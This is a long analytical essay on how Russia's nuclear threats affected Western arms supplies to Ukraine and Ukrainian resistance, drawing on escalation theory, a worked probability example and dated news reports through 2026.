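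American domestic politics probably deprived Ukraine of more ammunition than fear of escalation did. Congress held up a large military aid package for months before passing it in April 2024. The first shells and missiles from the $61 billion in aid reached Ukraine four days after Biden signed it, according to *U.S. Approved More Weapons for Ukraine. Now It's a Race Against Time* (Jakes, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024), so the army had plainly not needed months to move them. But some members of Congress wanted Biden to take more risks. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, called the administration "cowardly" for withholding ATACMS.

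Ukraine also contributed to some early delays. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that Ukrainian commanders were reluctant to share their plans with the Pentagon before the invasion, which made it harder to prepare and send weapons. The United States could hardly judge Ukraine's needs without knowing its war plans.

### Britain sent its missiles and Germany did not

The closest comparison is between Britain's Storm Shadow and Germany's Taurus. Both are cruise missiles that Ukraine can launch from aircraft at bridges and bunkers, and Britain announced the delivery of Storm Shadow in the same month that Ukraine formally asked for Taurus. Russia told Britain that it might hit British military targets in Ukraine and elsewhere, and told Germany that it would be entitled to strike the factories that made Taurus. Britain went ahead, but the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, refused, partly because he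 feared further escalation, according to AWP's *'Niemals aufgeben': Selenskyj hofft weiter auf den Taurus*.

Taurus can fly more than 500 km, farther than the Storm Shadows Britain sent, and Berlin worried that Ukraine would fire it deep into Russia. Ukraine also wanted to use it against the Crimean bridge, which Putin regards as a personal achievement. But Germany could have limited the targets, as Britain did. Training and technology therefore explain little of the difference between the British and German decisions.

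Britain has its own nuclear weapons and Germany does not, which may have made London less afraid of Russia. France, western Europe's other nuclear power, leaned towards the British position. But the United States has a far larger arsenal than either and waited longer than Britain to send comparable missiles. Having nuclear weapons can therefore be only part of the explanation, and leaders' views and domestic politics must have mattered too.

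Friedrich Merz sounded sympathetic to sending Taurus during his election campaign, but he did not send it after succeeding Scholz as chancellor in 2025. In a July 2026 interview, his defence minister, Boris Pistorius, gave a new reason for not sending it, saying that Ukraine no longer needed Taurus because its own drones and missiles were already doing serious damage to Russian infrastructure (Simsek 2026, *Berlin says Ukraine no longer needs German-made Taurus missiles*). Zelenskyy disagreed and was still asking for it in October. That month Germany promised Ukraine another billion euros for interceptor drones and long-range weapons, but not Taurus (ntv 2026, *Selenskyj lässt bei Wunsch nach deutschen Taurus nicht locker*).

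Germany was thus willing to pay for weapons that Ukraine would use against distant targets, but not to supply its own missile. This makes more sense if Berlin feared that Russia would treat Germany as a participant than if its main concern was the damage Ukraine might do to Russia.

Trump's refusal to send Tomahawks is the clearest reported case of a Russian warning affecting a particular decision. *Трамп не планує надавати Україні ракети Tomahawk* (Литвин, 2025) reports that he and Zelenskyy held tense talks at the White House on 17 October 2025. Trump did not provide the missiles, and *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that a conversation with Putin had persuaded him not to. Putin had warned that sending them would escalate the war and harm relations between Russia and the United States. *Раскрыты попытки американских чиновников передать Tomahawk Украине*, a summary of American and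 Ukrainian reports by the Russian news site Rambler, also quotes an unnamed White House official who feared that long-range strikes would wreck diplomacy before it started.

Trump was trying to broker a peace agreement, so Putin could threaten to stop cooperating as well as to escalate. None of these reports says that Putin mentioned nuclear weapons in the conversation. The episode is good evidence that Russian pressure worked, but weaker evidence that nuclear threats did.

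Worry about Moscow's reaction also affected American plans for Germany, a NATO member. In June 2026 officials said Washington was about to drop a plan for Tomahawks in Germany, partly because Russia might consider them escalatory (Orlova 2026, *US Set To Scrap Tomahawk Missile Plan For Germany*). A month later Merz announced that the United States had agreed to let Germany buy Tomahawks (ntv 2026, *Merz verkündet US-Zusage zu Tomahawk-Kauf*). Russia's likely reaction was therefore not decisive for a country with an American security guarantee. But selling missiles to Germany was also less dangerous than selling them to Ukraine, because Germany was not at war and had no plans to fire them at Russia.

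### Permission to fire into Russia

Biden repeatedly said in 2022 and 2023 that he would not send Ukraine rockets that could strike into Russia. His officials were at first also nervous about Crimea, but they later made clear that Ukraine could use American weapons against military targets anywhere within its recognised borders, including the peninsula. Using them in Russia remained off limits. By mid-2023 American officials thought Ukrainian attacks inside Russia were unlikely to provoke a Russian strike on a NATO country, though they had been reluctant to send some weapons for fear that Ukraine would use them in such attacks (News Sniffer's *Biden Administration Shrugs Off Ukraine's Attacks in Russia*, an archived copy of a *New York Times* article).

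In February 2024 Zelenskyy publicly promised never to use his partners' weapons outside occupied Ukrainian territory. Allison connects this to the aid package then stuck in Congress, where some members worried about escalation. Ukraine had a legal right to attack military targets in Russia in self-defence, but it could not afford to offend its largest supplier. The ban then came apart in stages:

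- May 2024: Russia attacked the Kharkiv region from across the border. Biden secretly allowed Ukraine to fire American weapons at military targets inside Russia that supported the attack. By early June Ukraine had used HIMARS to destroy air defences just across the border, and Russia warned the United States of "fatal consequences".

- August 2024: Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region with Western armour and artillery. NATO governments accepted this, and Britain confirmed that Ukraine could use British weapons there, except for Storm Shadow.

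- September 2024: Putin said that permission for long-range strikes would put NATO countries "at war with Russia". He argued that Ukraine could not carry out such strikes without Western satellites and specialists.

- November 2024: Biden allowed strikes deeper into Russia with ATACMS, in what Robertson (2024), in *US allows Ukraine to fire deeper into Russia ahead of Kursk battle*, calls the White House's latest reversal. Ukraine fired the missiles into Russia for the first time on the day Putin signed his new nuclear doctrine, as reported by Arhirova and Novikov (2024), in *Ukraine fires US-made longer-range missiles into Russia for first time*.

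Biden relaxed the rules twice, each time after a Russian escalation, which let him present the change as a response. Russia had opened another front in May 2024, and by November it had brought in thousands of North Korean soldiers. Domestic politics may also have affected the timing of the second permission. It came less than two weeks after Trump won the presidential election, when Biden was about to leave office and no longer had to worry about voters.

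In May 2025 Western allies disclosed that they had lifted all remaining limits on range, but at about the same time the Pentagon was blocking strikes. TRT World's *Pentagon restricts Ukraine's use of US long-range missiles against Russia* reports that the Pentagon had begun reviewing each Ukrainian request to fire long-range missiles into Russia, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had the final decision. Avaz's *Pentagon spriječio ukrajinske napade na Rusiju*, a Bosnian summary of the same *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that the Pentagon had refused at least one request. The review also covered Britain's Storm Shadow missile, because Ukraine needs American targeting data to use it. Washington could therefore prevent a strike in Russia even if Britain had supplied the missile and approved its use there.

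The 2025 restrictions were reportedly meant to coax Putin into peace talks, but Trump also worried about escalation. He called Biden's decision to allow strikes inside Russia "stupid" and said it would only make the war worse. In August he wrote that a country could hardly win without attacking its invader's territory, but the review stayed in place, according to Euronews' *Ukraine-Krieg* (2025).

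The United States later also objected to Ukraine's wider campaign of deep strikes, which relies heavily on weapons Ukraine makes itself. In November 2026, Pistorius called an American warning about the campaign "quite a stupid thing", according to Euronews' *US criticises Ukraine's 'deep strike' campaign against Russia* (2026). The British defence minister, Wes Streeting, said the strikes had helped degrade Putin's "war machine". Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official who designed the review of missile strikes, said Washington supported Ukraine's ability to hit Russia at medium range, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru.

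Fear of escalation seems to have limited public help more than secret help. While the United States was withholding missiles, its officers were guiding Ukraine's battle strategy and passing precise targeting information to its soldiers, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in the Deccan Herald. This involved Americans in the fighting more directly than delivering missiles would have, but Washington could keep it quiet. It could not have hidden a strike on a Russian airfield with an American missile.

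### Did planted intelligence stop supplies in autumn 2022?

Ukrainian Major General Illia Pavlenko makes a much bigger claim about the effect of nuclear threats. In RBC-Ukraine's *Nuclear blackmail and disinformation*, he says Russia fed the West false reports of nuclear preparations through channels such as agents it had already exposed. He believes those reports frightened the White House into suspending arms supplies after Ukraine's breakthrough in the Kharkiv region in September 2022, and says the war might have gone very differently without the suspension.

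Pavlenko offers no documents, and he says of his central claim, that Russia planted the intelligence, "We don't know this for sure." He infers it partly from how the White House reacted. American agencies did warn Biden that autumn about possible nuclear use, but this does not establish that Russia had planted the information. Pavlenko also describes changes to Russia's nuclear doctrine as a way of making such leaks more convincing, but Russia revised its doctrine in 2024, two years after this alleged leak.

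Public announcements count against a general halt in US arms supplies. The Pentagon announced new packages for Ukraine on 4, 14 and 28 October 2022, the first of which included more HIMARS launchers. Patriots were announced in December and Western tanks in January. Announced weapons can take weeks or months to arrive, so deliveries could have slowed even as the announcements continued. The administration also continued to refuse to send ATACMS. Pavlenko may be remembering a real shortage at the front, but he has not shown that the United States suspended supplies, let alone that it did so because of a Russian deception.

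### What the delays and limits cost

Giles (2023) argues in *Russian nuclear intimidation* that fear of nuclear use made Western governments less willing to give Ukraine the support it needed to win. Allison also judges that American policy was overcautious, "certainly from early 2023", and that the slow flow of arms let Russia turn the conflict into a war of attrition that favoured it. By early 2023 the nuclear scare of the previous autumn had passed, and Biden had seen Russia accept a long series of weapons deliveries without attacking a NATO country.

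Critics often begin earlier, with the HIMARS rocket launchers. Luke Coffey of the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, credits Biden with rushing aid to Ukraine in the first weeks of the war, but notes that the launchers arrived only after Russia had captured the port of Mariupol in May 2022. Earlier delivery would probably not have saved the city, which was deep behind Russian lines and had been surrounded since early March, but it might well have saved Ukrainian lives in Donbas that spring, where Russian artillery heavily outgunned the defenders.

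The delays may have mattered more in the 2023 counteroffensive, Ukraine's attempt to break through Russian lines in the south. *Ukraine Is Getting Its Abrams—but Not What It Really Wants*, a *Foreign Policy* article reposted by Daily Moscow, reports that the offensive had stalled on ditches and anti-tank obstacles by September, when American Abrams tanks were still several days from delivery. Ukraine had HIMARS, Storm Shadow and German tanks, but it had no F-16s and did not receive its first ATACMS until October.

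Russia's army was in retreat in the autumn of 2022, and it used the following winter and spring to build those defences along the southern front. The same Western tanks would probably have achieved more if Ukraine had received them before the Russians dug in, although its crews would still have needed training. Ukraine also made the offensive harder by committing large numbers of men and supplies to a failed campaign to retake the ruined city of Bakhmut. Earlier deliveries would have improved Ukraine's chances, but nobody can know whether they would have produced a breakthrough.

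The harm from delay is easier to see in the Kharkiv region in May 2024. Satellite pictures had shown Russian forces gathering just across the border, and Ukraine asked for permission to hit them with American weapons before they attacked. Coffey writes that the White House refused every request for fear of escalation. Ukraine already had the launchers and knew where the targets were, so it needed only Washington's consent. Biden gave it after Russian troops had already crossed the border.

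Ukraine's shortage of ammunition, for which Congress bore much of the responsibility, also made Kharkiv harder to defend. On 10 May, the day the attack began, the administration announced another $400 million in weapons, including Patriot ammunition (Responsible Statecraft, 2022, keeps a running list of such packages). Even with permission to fire American weapons into Russia, Ukraine might not have been able to stop the attack entirely. But the ban let Russia assemble its troops safely within reach of Ukrainian rockets, and it is hard to see what the United States gained from it. Biden lifted that part of the ban within weeks, and Russia responded with more threats.

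American lawmakers made a similar point at the time. The Kyiv Independent quoted Rick Larsen, a Democratic congressman who joined 12 colleagues in writing to the administration, as saying Biden was worried about escalation "when Russia's already escalated".

Ukraine also wanted ATACMS to strike the airfields used by Russian jets that dropped glide bombs, which are heavy, winged bombs that pilots can release from a safe distance. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, argued in September 2024 that this would achieve little because Russia had already moved those aircraft beyond the missiles' range. He also said that no single weapon would decide the war.

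Austin had a point about the aircraft, but it also supports the critics, because Russia had months to move its jets while Washington publicly debated whether to allow the strikes. If the United States had given permission quietly and early, Ukraine might have hit more of them on the ground. Even the threat of ATACMS was useful to Ukraine, since jets based farther away take longer to reach the front and can fly fewer missions. Russia would also have found large ammunition depots and command posts harder to move than jets.

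A weapon can be worth sending even if it does not win the war, so the fact that no single weapon was decisive is not a good reason for withholding one. It is also no answer to the critics' main complaint, which is that the patrons delayed several weapons that would have worked better together. Ukraine could have used ATACMS against Russian headquarters and supply depots while tanks attacked the front and F-16s protected them from the air. Instead, these weapons arrived over about 18 months.

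The stronger defence of Biden's policy is that gradual supply avoided a wider war. The director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, said the United States wanted to support Ukraine without ending up "in World War III". The administration added new weapons in steps and watched for a Russian reaction after each one. McCaul replied that fear of escalation had proved "completely and utterly wrong" every time Biden had delayed a weapon. His conclusion does not quite follow, because Russia might have reacted more violently if all the weapons had arrived at once. Nor can the administration show that faster deliveries would have led to a wider war.

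Britain sent Ukraine long-range Storm Shadow missiles in 2023, while the United States was still refusing to, and Russia did not attack Britain. This gives some support to critics of Western caution. But Ukraine could at first use the missiles only in occupied territory, so the delivery did not prove that strikes deep inside Russia would be equally safe. The US ban on firing American weapons at Russian forces across the border from Kharkiv is harder to defend. By May 2024 Ukraine had been hitting Russian territory with its own drones for over a year, and the proposed targets were soldiers preparing to invade.

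## Why could Ukraine and its patrons cross Russia's red lines without a nuclear response?

The most likely reason is that no single crossing gave Putin enough cause to use a nuclear weapon. Ukraine's patrons increased their support in small steps and kept their own troops out of the fighting, and Putin worded his threats vaguely enough that he did not have to act when someone ignored them. This is an inference from Russia's behaviour, since nobody outside the Kremlin knows which crossings, if any, he considered answering with a nuclear strike.

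### Leaving something to chance

Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying one out could destroy the country that made it. Schelling proposed the "threat that leaves something to chance" as a solution in a confidential 1959 RAND memo, released only in 2021. A leader who makes such a threat takes a step that raises the danger of nuclear war. His message is "I may or I may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." The political scientist Janice Gross Stein discusses the memo in *Escalation Management in Ukraine*.

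Schelling pictured two mountaineers tied together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one of them can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, until the other gives in. This works only if he really gives up some control over whether they fall.

Putin gave up very little control over Russia's nuclear weapons. His alert order of February 2022 had little physical effect, and he did not take nuclear weapons out of storage for use in Ukraine. Allison finds no clear evidence that he let local commanders decide when to fire them. Stein therefore thinks Russia only "weakly approximated" Schelling's strategy. Putin talked about the danger of nuclear war but did little to increase it, so a patron that sent Ukraine a new missile was unlikely to set one off by accident. Putin would have had to start one deliberately, knowing that the United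 States had threatened severe consequences and that China and India opposed nuclear use.

Russian commanders sometimes reduced the uncertainty about nuclear escalation. In the autumn of 2022, Gerasimov went through Russia's conditions for nuclear use in a long phone call with Mark Milley, then the most senior American general. Stein thinks the call helped calm the crisis, but notes that it also made a nuclear threat more believable if those conditions arose. According to Allison, Russia also notified the United States before it fired the Oreshnik missile at Dnipro in November 2024. Putin could have launched it without warning if he had wanted Washington to fear an accident. Baev (2024), in *Escalation Management*, judged that the strike had a far greater strategic than material effect.

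### Eroding a limit by small steps

In the late 1940s the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics* (2021) recounts how Schelling adapted the idea to the Cold War. A state can begin an intrusion "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then enlarge it gradually. Its opponent never faces a sudden challenge that would justify carrying out a threat, and each step it lets pass makes it harder to explain why the next is intolerable.

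Allison sees the same process in Western aid to Ukraine. He quotes the Russian analyst Sergei Markov, who said the Americans had decided to cut Russia's big red lines into "dozens of small thin red threads" and cross them bit by bit.

Russian leaders had threatened that any attack on Crimea would "ignite judgment day", and in early 2023 Blinken reportedly told experts that a Ukrainian campaign to retake the peninsula would be a red line for Russia. Ukraine did not launch such a campaign, but it kept attacking targets there. In May 2023 Britain sent Storm Shadow missiles, which could reach Crimea. Ukraine's attacks eventually forced the Russian navy to retreat from the peninsula, but no single attack looked like the loss of Crimea itself.

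Russia also weakened its red lines by drawing them too broadly. When Putin declared four more Ukrainian regions Russian in September 2022, the everyday fighting there became, by his definition, attacks on Russia. He did not respond with nuclear weapons, so later attacks on undisputed Russian land were a smaller step. He had said in 2021 that Russia would decide "in each specific case" where its red lines ran, which let him claim a great deal but also overlook a crossing without obviously breaking his word.

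### George's ground rules

Alexander George studied how the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided fighting each other. In 1988 he described a "basic rule of prudence", under which neither superpower attacked the other's forces. It followed that neither should let a regional ally drag it into such a fight. Below this rule were the looser limits on weapons, targets, participants and geography that Allison borrowed for his study of Ukraine. The superpowers improvised these limits for particular conflicts. Each side inferred them from what the other said, did and refrained from doing, so either could easily misread them.

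The table gives one test of each limit during the war in Ukraine.

| Limit | Test | What became of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | May 2023: the United States agreed that allies could supply F-16s, which Lavrov called "an unacceptable escalation" | The patrons dropped it |
| Targets | May 2024: Ukraine attacked Russian early-warning radars | Washington objected, but Ukraine attacked nuclear-capable bombers a year later |
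| Participants | February 2024: Macron refused to rule out sending Western troops to Ukraine | Other leading NATO members ruled them out |
| Geography | August 2024: Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region | The patrons accepted the incursion |

The limit on who took part in the war held best. After Macron's remark about sending Western troops to Ukraine, the Kremlin spokesman Peskov said that their presence would make war with NATO inevitable, and Putin spoke of a nuclear conflict that could destroy civilisation. Germany, Britain and Poland all said they would not send troops. The United States opposed sending even military trainers, because Russia might bomb their bases and the war might spread to NATO territory. By mid-March Putin was calmer. He pointed to Biden's promise not to send American soldiers and said he did not think a head-on collision was getting closer.

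Putin's change of tone suggests he was more worried about fighting NATO's armies than about any particular weapon. But Ukraine's patrons never sent combat troops, so nobody knows whether Russia would have responded to them with nuclear weapons, conventional attacks or only more threats.

Russia struck throughout Ukraine with nearly every non-nuclear weapon it had, but it avoided openly attacking NATO territory. Stein points out that it also did not attack the convoys carrying Western weapons from NATO countries to Ukraine. She attributes this partly to NATO's stronger conventional forces and partly to Biden's promise that those forces would not fight Russia unless it attacked an ally. Mutual restraint benefited both sides, since Russia could fight Ukraine without also fighting NATO, and the patrons could arm Ukraine without Russia bombing their depots.

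### Learning by doing

Biden also set limits on his own policy. He said the United States did not want a war between NATO and Russia, would not send troops unless Russia attacked it or an ally, would not try to overthrow Putin, and was not helping Ukraine strike beyond its borders. He warned that any Russian use of nuclear weapons would have severe consequences.

Within these limits, American officials increased their aid step by step and watched how Russia reacted, which Stein calls "learning by doing". When Russia did not respond to a step, one official summed up the reasoning as "can we do the next thing?" The patrons paid attention to Russian threats, but Allison thinks their approach was better suited to noticing real changes in Russia's nuclear forces, such as warheads leaving storage.

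Stein wrote in the summer of 2023, before the most provocative crossings of Russia's red lines. By then, American officials were already more confident that they could tell which kinds of aid would only anger Moscow, and they had begun to relax their own limits. Kyiv was still promising not to fire Western weapons into Russia, but Washington had indicated that it would not object if Ukraine struck back with its own weapons.

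### Why someone has to go first

Two governments can learn from the same events and still act at different times, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two patrons both think that crossing a red line has a 1-in-20 chance of leading to nuclear use. Each crossing that doesn't lead to nuclear use lowers their estimate, and after *n* such crossings both put the risk of the next one at 1/(20 + *n*). This formula follows from Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, provided that their initial belief is as firm as if they had already seen 20 crossings, one of which ended in nuclear use.

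The bold patron acts when the estimated risk is below 6 per cent, and the cautious patron when it is below 4 per cent.

| Uneventful crossings so far | Estimated risk of the next | Bold patron | Cautious patron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/20, or 5.0% | Acts | Waits |
| 3 | 1/23, or 4.3% | Acts | Waits |
| 5 | 1/25, or 4.0% | Acts | Waits |
| 6 | 1/26, or 3.8% | Acts | Acts |

The patrons always agree about the danger but differ on how much of it to accept. On its own, the cautious patron would wait forever, because without any crossings its estimate would stay at 5 per cent and it would never learn whether it was right to hold back.

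Learning from the bold patron's crossings is also risky. On the same assumptions, the chance that the first six all pass without nuclear use is 19/20 × 20/21 × 21/22 × 22/23 × 23/24 × 24/25 = 19/25, or 76 per cent. Before the first crossing, both patrons should therefore expect a 24 per cent chance that at least one of the six will end in nuclear use. The cautious patron learns from the crossings without ordering any of them, but it might still suffer the consequences if one led to nuclear use.

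Britain acted roughly like the bold patron in the example when it sent Storm Shadow missiles to Ukraine. Germany fits the example less well, because it kept refusing to send Taurus missiles even though Russia had not attacked Britain in response. Scholz may have been willing to accept less risk than the cautious patron in the example, or he may have thought that Russia's treatment of a nuclear power was weak evidence of how it would treat Germany, which has no nuclear weapons.

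Ukraine was often bolder than any of its patrons and did not always ask them before acting. It was already under attack and could lose its independence, so it had reason to accept risks that governments in Washington or Berlin would not.

### The hardest tests

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two of the radar stations that warn Russia of incoming nuclear missiles. Allison notes that Russia's doctrine, read literally, could be taken to justify nuclear retaliation for the strikes. An American official complained that the stations had played no part in the war against Ukraine, and warned that Russia might think its nuclear deterrent was under attack. The United States stressed that Ukraine had made the drones itself.

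Damage to such a radar could have been dangerous whatever Ukraine intended, because a country with impaired radar may mistake something harmless for an attack. Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. In early June Putin threatened to arm states or groups that might strike Western facilities, but he was responding to the use of Western weapons against Russian territory, not specifically to the radar strikes.

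The Kursk incursion that August was a much more visible challenge, because Ukrainian soldiers occupied undisputed Russian land using Western weapons. Ukraine had not told NATO governments beforehand, so they could not forbid the operation. Putin declared an "anti-terrorist" operation and did not step up his nuclear threats. That label made the incursion sound like a police matter rather than a foreign invasion that might demand a nuclear response. Russia brought in North Korean soldiers that autumn, at first to the Kursk region, which was a serious but conventional escalation.

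Zelenskyy said the incursion had shown that "the whole naïve, illusory concept of so-called red lines" had crumbled. He was trying to persuade his patrons to give him long-range weapons, and he overstated his case. Putin had tolerated the temporary loss of some borderland to Ukraine, but that did not mean he would tolerate NATO troops or the collapse of his army. Russia also revised its nuclear doctrine three months later, and a similar incursion would now come closer to meeting the published conditions for nuclear use.

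In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed many strategic bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces. Ukraine had a stronger justification than for the radar strikes because Russia had used the bombers to launch long-range missiles at Ukrainian targets. According to Allison, no non-nuclear state had ever done such damage to a nuclear deterrent. Russia continued its conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukraine but did not use a nuclear weapon. The loss was serious, but Russia could still have retaliated against a nuclear attack with its land-based missiles and submarines.

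By the summer of 2026, Ukraine's deep strikes were reaching Moscow as well as refineries and power facilities, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *How Russia's War on Ukraine is Reshaping Europe's Defense Strategy* (2026). The targets included an oil facility near the Kremlin, according to *Has the Russian-Ukraine War Reached a Turning Point Favoring Ukraine?* (2026), a survey of commentary by Russia Matters, a research project at Harvard.

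Russia responded to this pressure with more nuclear signals. Putin announced a test of the Sarmat intercontinental missile on 12 May, and Russia held nuclear drills with Belarus the same month. EA WorldView's *Kyiv’s Drone Strikes Rock Moscow* (2026) describes the drills as mostly bluster, though it links them to the Kremlin's concern about the strikes. *Surge in nuclear brinksmanship cannot regain Russia’s position of strength*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, presents the missile test as the first in a series of threats that brought Putin disappointing results. The test may not have been a reply to any particular Ukrainian attack, since such tests take time to prepare.

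Putin also had a way to stop the deep strikes without escalating. On 28 June he disclosed that Ukraine had proposed that both sides halt them and confine the fighting to four Ukrainian regions. He appeared to reject the offer, saying Kyiv was seeking "salvation" for its troops, according to Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, June 22–29, 2026* (2026). He evidently preferred enduring Ukraine's strikes to giving up his own, which suggests that he could still tolerate the campaign.

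### Does past safety predict future safety?

These events are hard to learn from mainly because they were not alike. A Patriot battery shoots down missiles over Kyiv, while a drone attack on an early-warning radar affects Russia's ability to detect a nuclear attack. If Russia tolerates ten deliveries of air-defence missiles, an eleventh is probably safe too, but a strike on another radar may not be. The patrons also tended to first approve the steps that worried them least, so the steps they had not yet taken were probably riskier.

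Stein suggests that Russia may also have held back partly because Ukraine's patrons kept their steps small, so their cautious crossings of its red lines are weak evidence of how it would react to bolder ones.

Even if the crossings were identical, getting through several without a nuclear response would be only weak evidence that another was safe. If each had a 5 per cent chance of causing nuclear use, ten in a row would still pass without it about 60 per cent of the time. Ten independent crossings with a 1 per cent risk each have a combined risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, so a government that judges every step acceptable can end up taking a risk it would have refused at the start. Real crossings are not independent, because Putin might get used to them, or he might put up with nine humiliations and react violently to the tenth.

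Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat whom Stein quotes, warned that with small steps "most likely you will not know that you have crossed the red line." Putin himself may not know in advance where his red lines are. Stein argues that leaders sometimes discover what they want only when they have to choose, and that Putin's limits could change with events on the battlefield. She also warns against assuming that he would not use nuclear weapons because doing so would be irrational. Early in 2022, before he invaded Ukraine, many analysts thought he would not invade because it would be irrational.

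Defeat could change Putin's calculations most. Psychologists have found that people facing a sure loss tend to take bigger risks to avoid it, and Stein thinks Putin did this in the autumn of 2022 when he mobilised 300,000 men at some risk to his own rule. But that was a conventional gamble, and he still had other options. If Russia's conventional forces continued to perform badly, he might rely more on nuclear ones.

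In *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats* (2026), Adam Stulberg, a professor of international affairs, argues that the danger of Russian nuclear use had grown by July 2026. He acknowledges that Russia has threatened far more than it has done, but thinks its battlefield setbacks and Ukraine's bolder strikes have made the threats more credible again. Each Ukrainian attack on nuclear bombers and other strategic assets is too small to be an attempt to disarm Russia, but the combined damage could make Russia fear for the survival of its nuclear forces. Stulberg suggests that Russia might then consider a preventive nuclear strike on Ukraine worth the risk.

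His point about setbacks is persuasive because it fits the autumn of 2022, when American intelligence saw the greatest danger in a Russian collapse. The idea of a preventive strike is less convincing. Ukraine has mainly threatened Russia's bombers, not the missiles and submarines that Russia would also use to retaliate against the United States. A nuclear strike on Ukraine might not stop further drone attacks, since small teams can launch drones from many places. It would also risk bringing American forces into the war.

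Other writers disagree with Stulberg about how credible the threats are. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* argues that events had exposed the threats as hollow by late October 2025, but it predates Ukraine's 2026 campaign. In the summer of 2026, Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist, thought continued Ukrainian success could drive Putin towards a "game-changing attack" but considered tactical nuclear use "extremely unlikely". His comments appear in Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, June 29–July 6, 2026* (2026), which also quotes a claim that Western decision-makers believe Xi has warned Putin against using nuclear weapons.

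Russia may not have been losing as badly as some of these arguments assume. Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, July 6–13, 2026* (2026) quotes Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the former commander of Ukraine's armed forces, calling the belief that Russia had effectively lost a "dangerous misreading." Ukraine continued its deep strikes through the autumn, and by early December Russia had still not used a nuclear weapon. This is only weak evidence against Stulberg, who argued only that the risk had risen. Russia's army was still advancing, though very slowly, so Putin had not yet faced the kind of defeat that most worried American intelligence in 2022.

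## What have the threats achieved, and against whom?

Russia's nuclear threats did not make Ukraine surrender, accept the loss of its land or stop attacking. They probably made some voters in the countries supporting Ukraine more cautious and slowed the supply of arms. Those countries also kept their own troops out of the war, but Biden had already ruled out sending American troops before the invasion began. Russia's nuclear arsenal and the lack of any commitment to fight for Ukraine probably each influenced that decision more than anything Putin said.

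### Ukraine kept fighting

Russia's red line around the land it annexed does not seem to have slowed Ukrainian troops. When Putin announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions on 30 September 2022, he called on Kyiv to cease fire and said the regions' status was not open to discussion. The next day Ukrainian troops retook Lyman, a town in one of those regions, and six weeks later they entered the city of Kherson, the capital of another.

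Most Ukrainians supported this defiance. *At any cost* (Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022. Participants judged strategies with different political outcomes, numbers of deaths and risks of nuclear attack. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how each one changed people's choices. Participants rejected political and territorial concessions whatever the costs, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, and 79 per cent opposed every option that would lead to a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv.

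In a survey for the Munich Security Conference, reported by Euromaidan Press, the vast majority of Ukrainians said they would keep fighting even after a nuclear strike. A real strike might change many minds. But a leader who threatens one wants people to give in before it happens, and these respondents expected to fight on even after it.

Ukrainians later became more willing to compromise on some points. In *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026) repeated the original experiment and added a version with higher costs, surveying 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025. Respondents still categorically rejected Russian control, but their resistance to neutrality and to ceding territory had weakened. Nearly three years of conventional war explain this better than nuclear threats, which were most intense in 2022,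 when Ukrainians were least willing to compromise.

Ukraine had less to gain than its backers by yielding to a nuclear threat, since surrender would have meant losing the independence it was fighting for. Specialists also doubted that Russia would carry out the threat. In the autumn of 2025, 20 of the 25 foreign policy experts in Democratic Initiatives Foundation's *The nuclear factor in the Russian-Ukrainian war* thought Russian nuclear use against Ukraine was unlikely or impossible, and five thought it was likely. But Ukraine's defiance is only a limited test of Russian nuclear coercion, because Russia directed most of its threats at other countries.

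### Why the patrons stayed out

In December 2021, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, Biden told reporters that he was not considering sending American troops to defend it, because the American obligation to NATO allies did not extend to Ukraine. He said this more than two months before Putin issued his warning on the day of the invasion. CSIS therefore raises the possibility that NATO's members were "never deterred from doing something they never intended to do".

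That is a good reason to doubt that the threats of 2022 kept NATO out. But Russia's nuclear weapons themselves, even without a new threat from Putin, may be why Biden never intended to fight. Two weeks before the invasion, he said he would not send troops even to rescue Americans from Ukraine, because Americans and Russians shooting at each other would mean a world war.

Soon after the invasion, Zelenskyy made a more limited request, asking NATO to impose a no-fly zone over Ukraine. NATO refused on 4 March 2022. Jens Stoltenberg, then its secretary general, said that enforcing the zone would mean shooting down Russian planes and could lead to a full-scale war in Europe. The next day Putin said Russia would treat any country that imposed a no-fly zone as a participant in the war. NATO had refused before this specific warning, but its governments already knew about his invasion speech and the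 nuclear alert.

Low stakes can explain part of the patrons' restraint. *Did Germany Contribute to Deterrence Failure against Russia in Early 2022* finds that before the invasion Germany deliberately avoided threatening Russia militarily or sending arms to Ukraine, although its arms industry and economic power gave it considerable leverage over Russia. Germany made that choice before Putin began his wartime nuclear threats.

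Low stakes did not stop NATO from enforcing no-fly zones over Bosnia in the 1990s and Libya in 2011. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and both were far weaker than Russia. By the end of March 2022, the Russian army had retreated from Kyiv and looked much weaker than Western governments had expected, yet none of Ukraine's larger backers reconsidered sending troops. If they had feared only Russia's conventional forces, some of them should have become bolder.

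Russia's nuclear weapons and the modest American stake in Ukraine probably combined to keep the United States from intervening. The United States has promised to defend Poland, which means accepting a risk of nuclear war with Russia, so the risk alone does not rule out fighting. It was unwilling to accept the same risk for Ukraine, to which it had no such commitment. Without Russia's nuclear weapons, intervention would have been less dangerous, and the American stake might have been enough to justify at least a no-fly zone.

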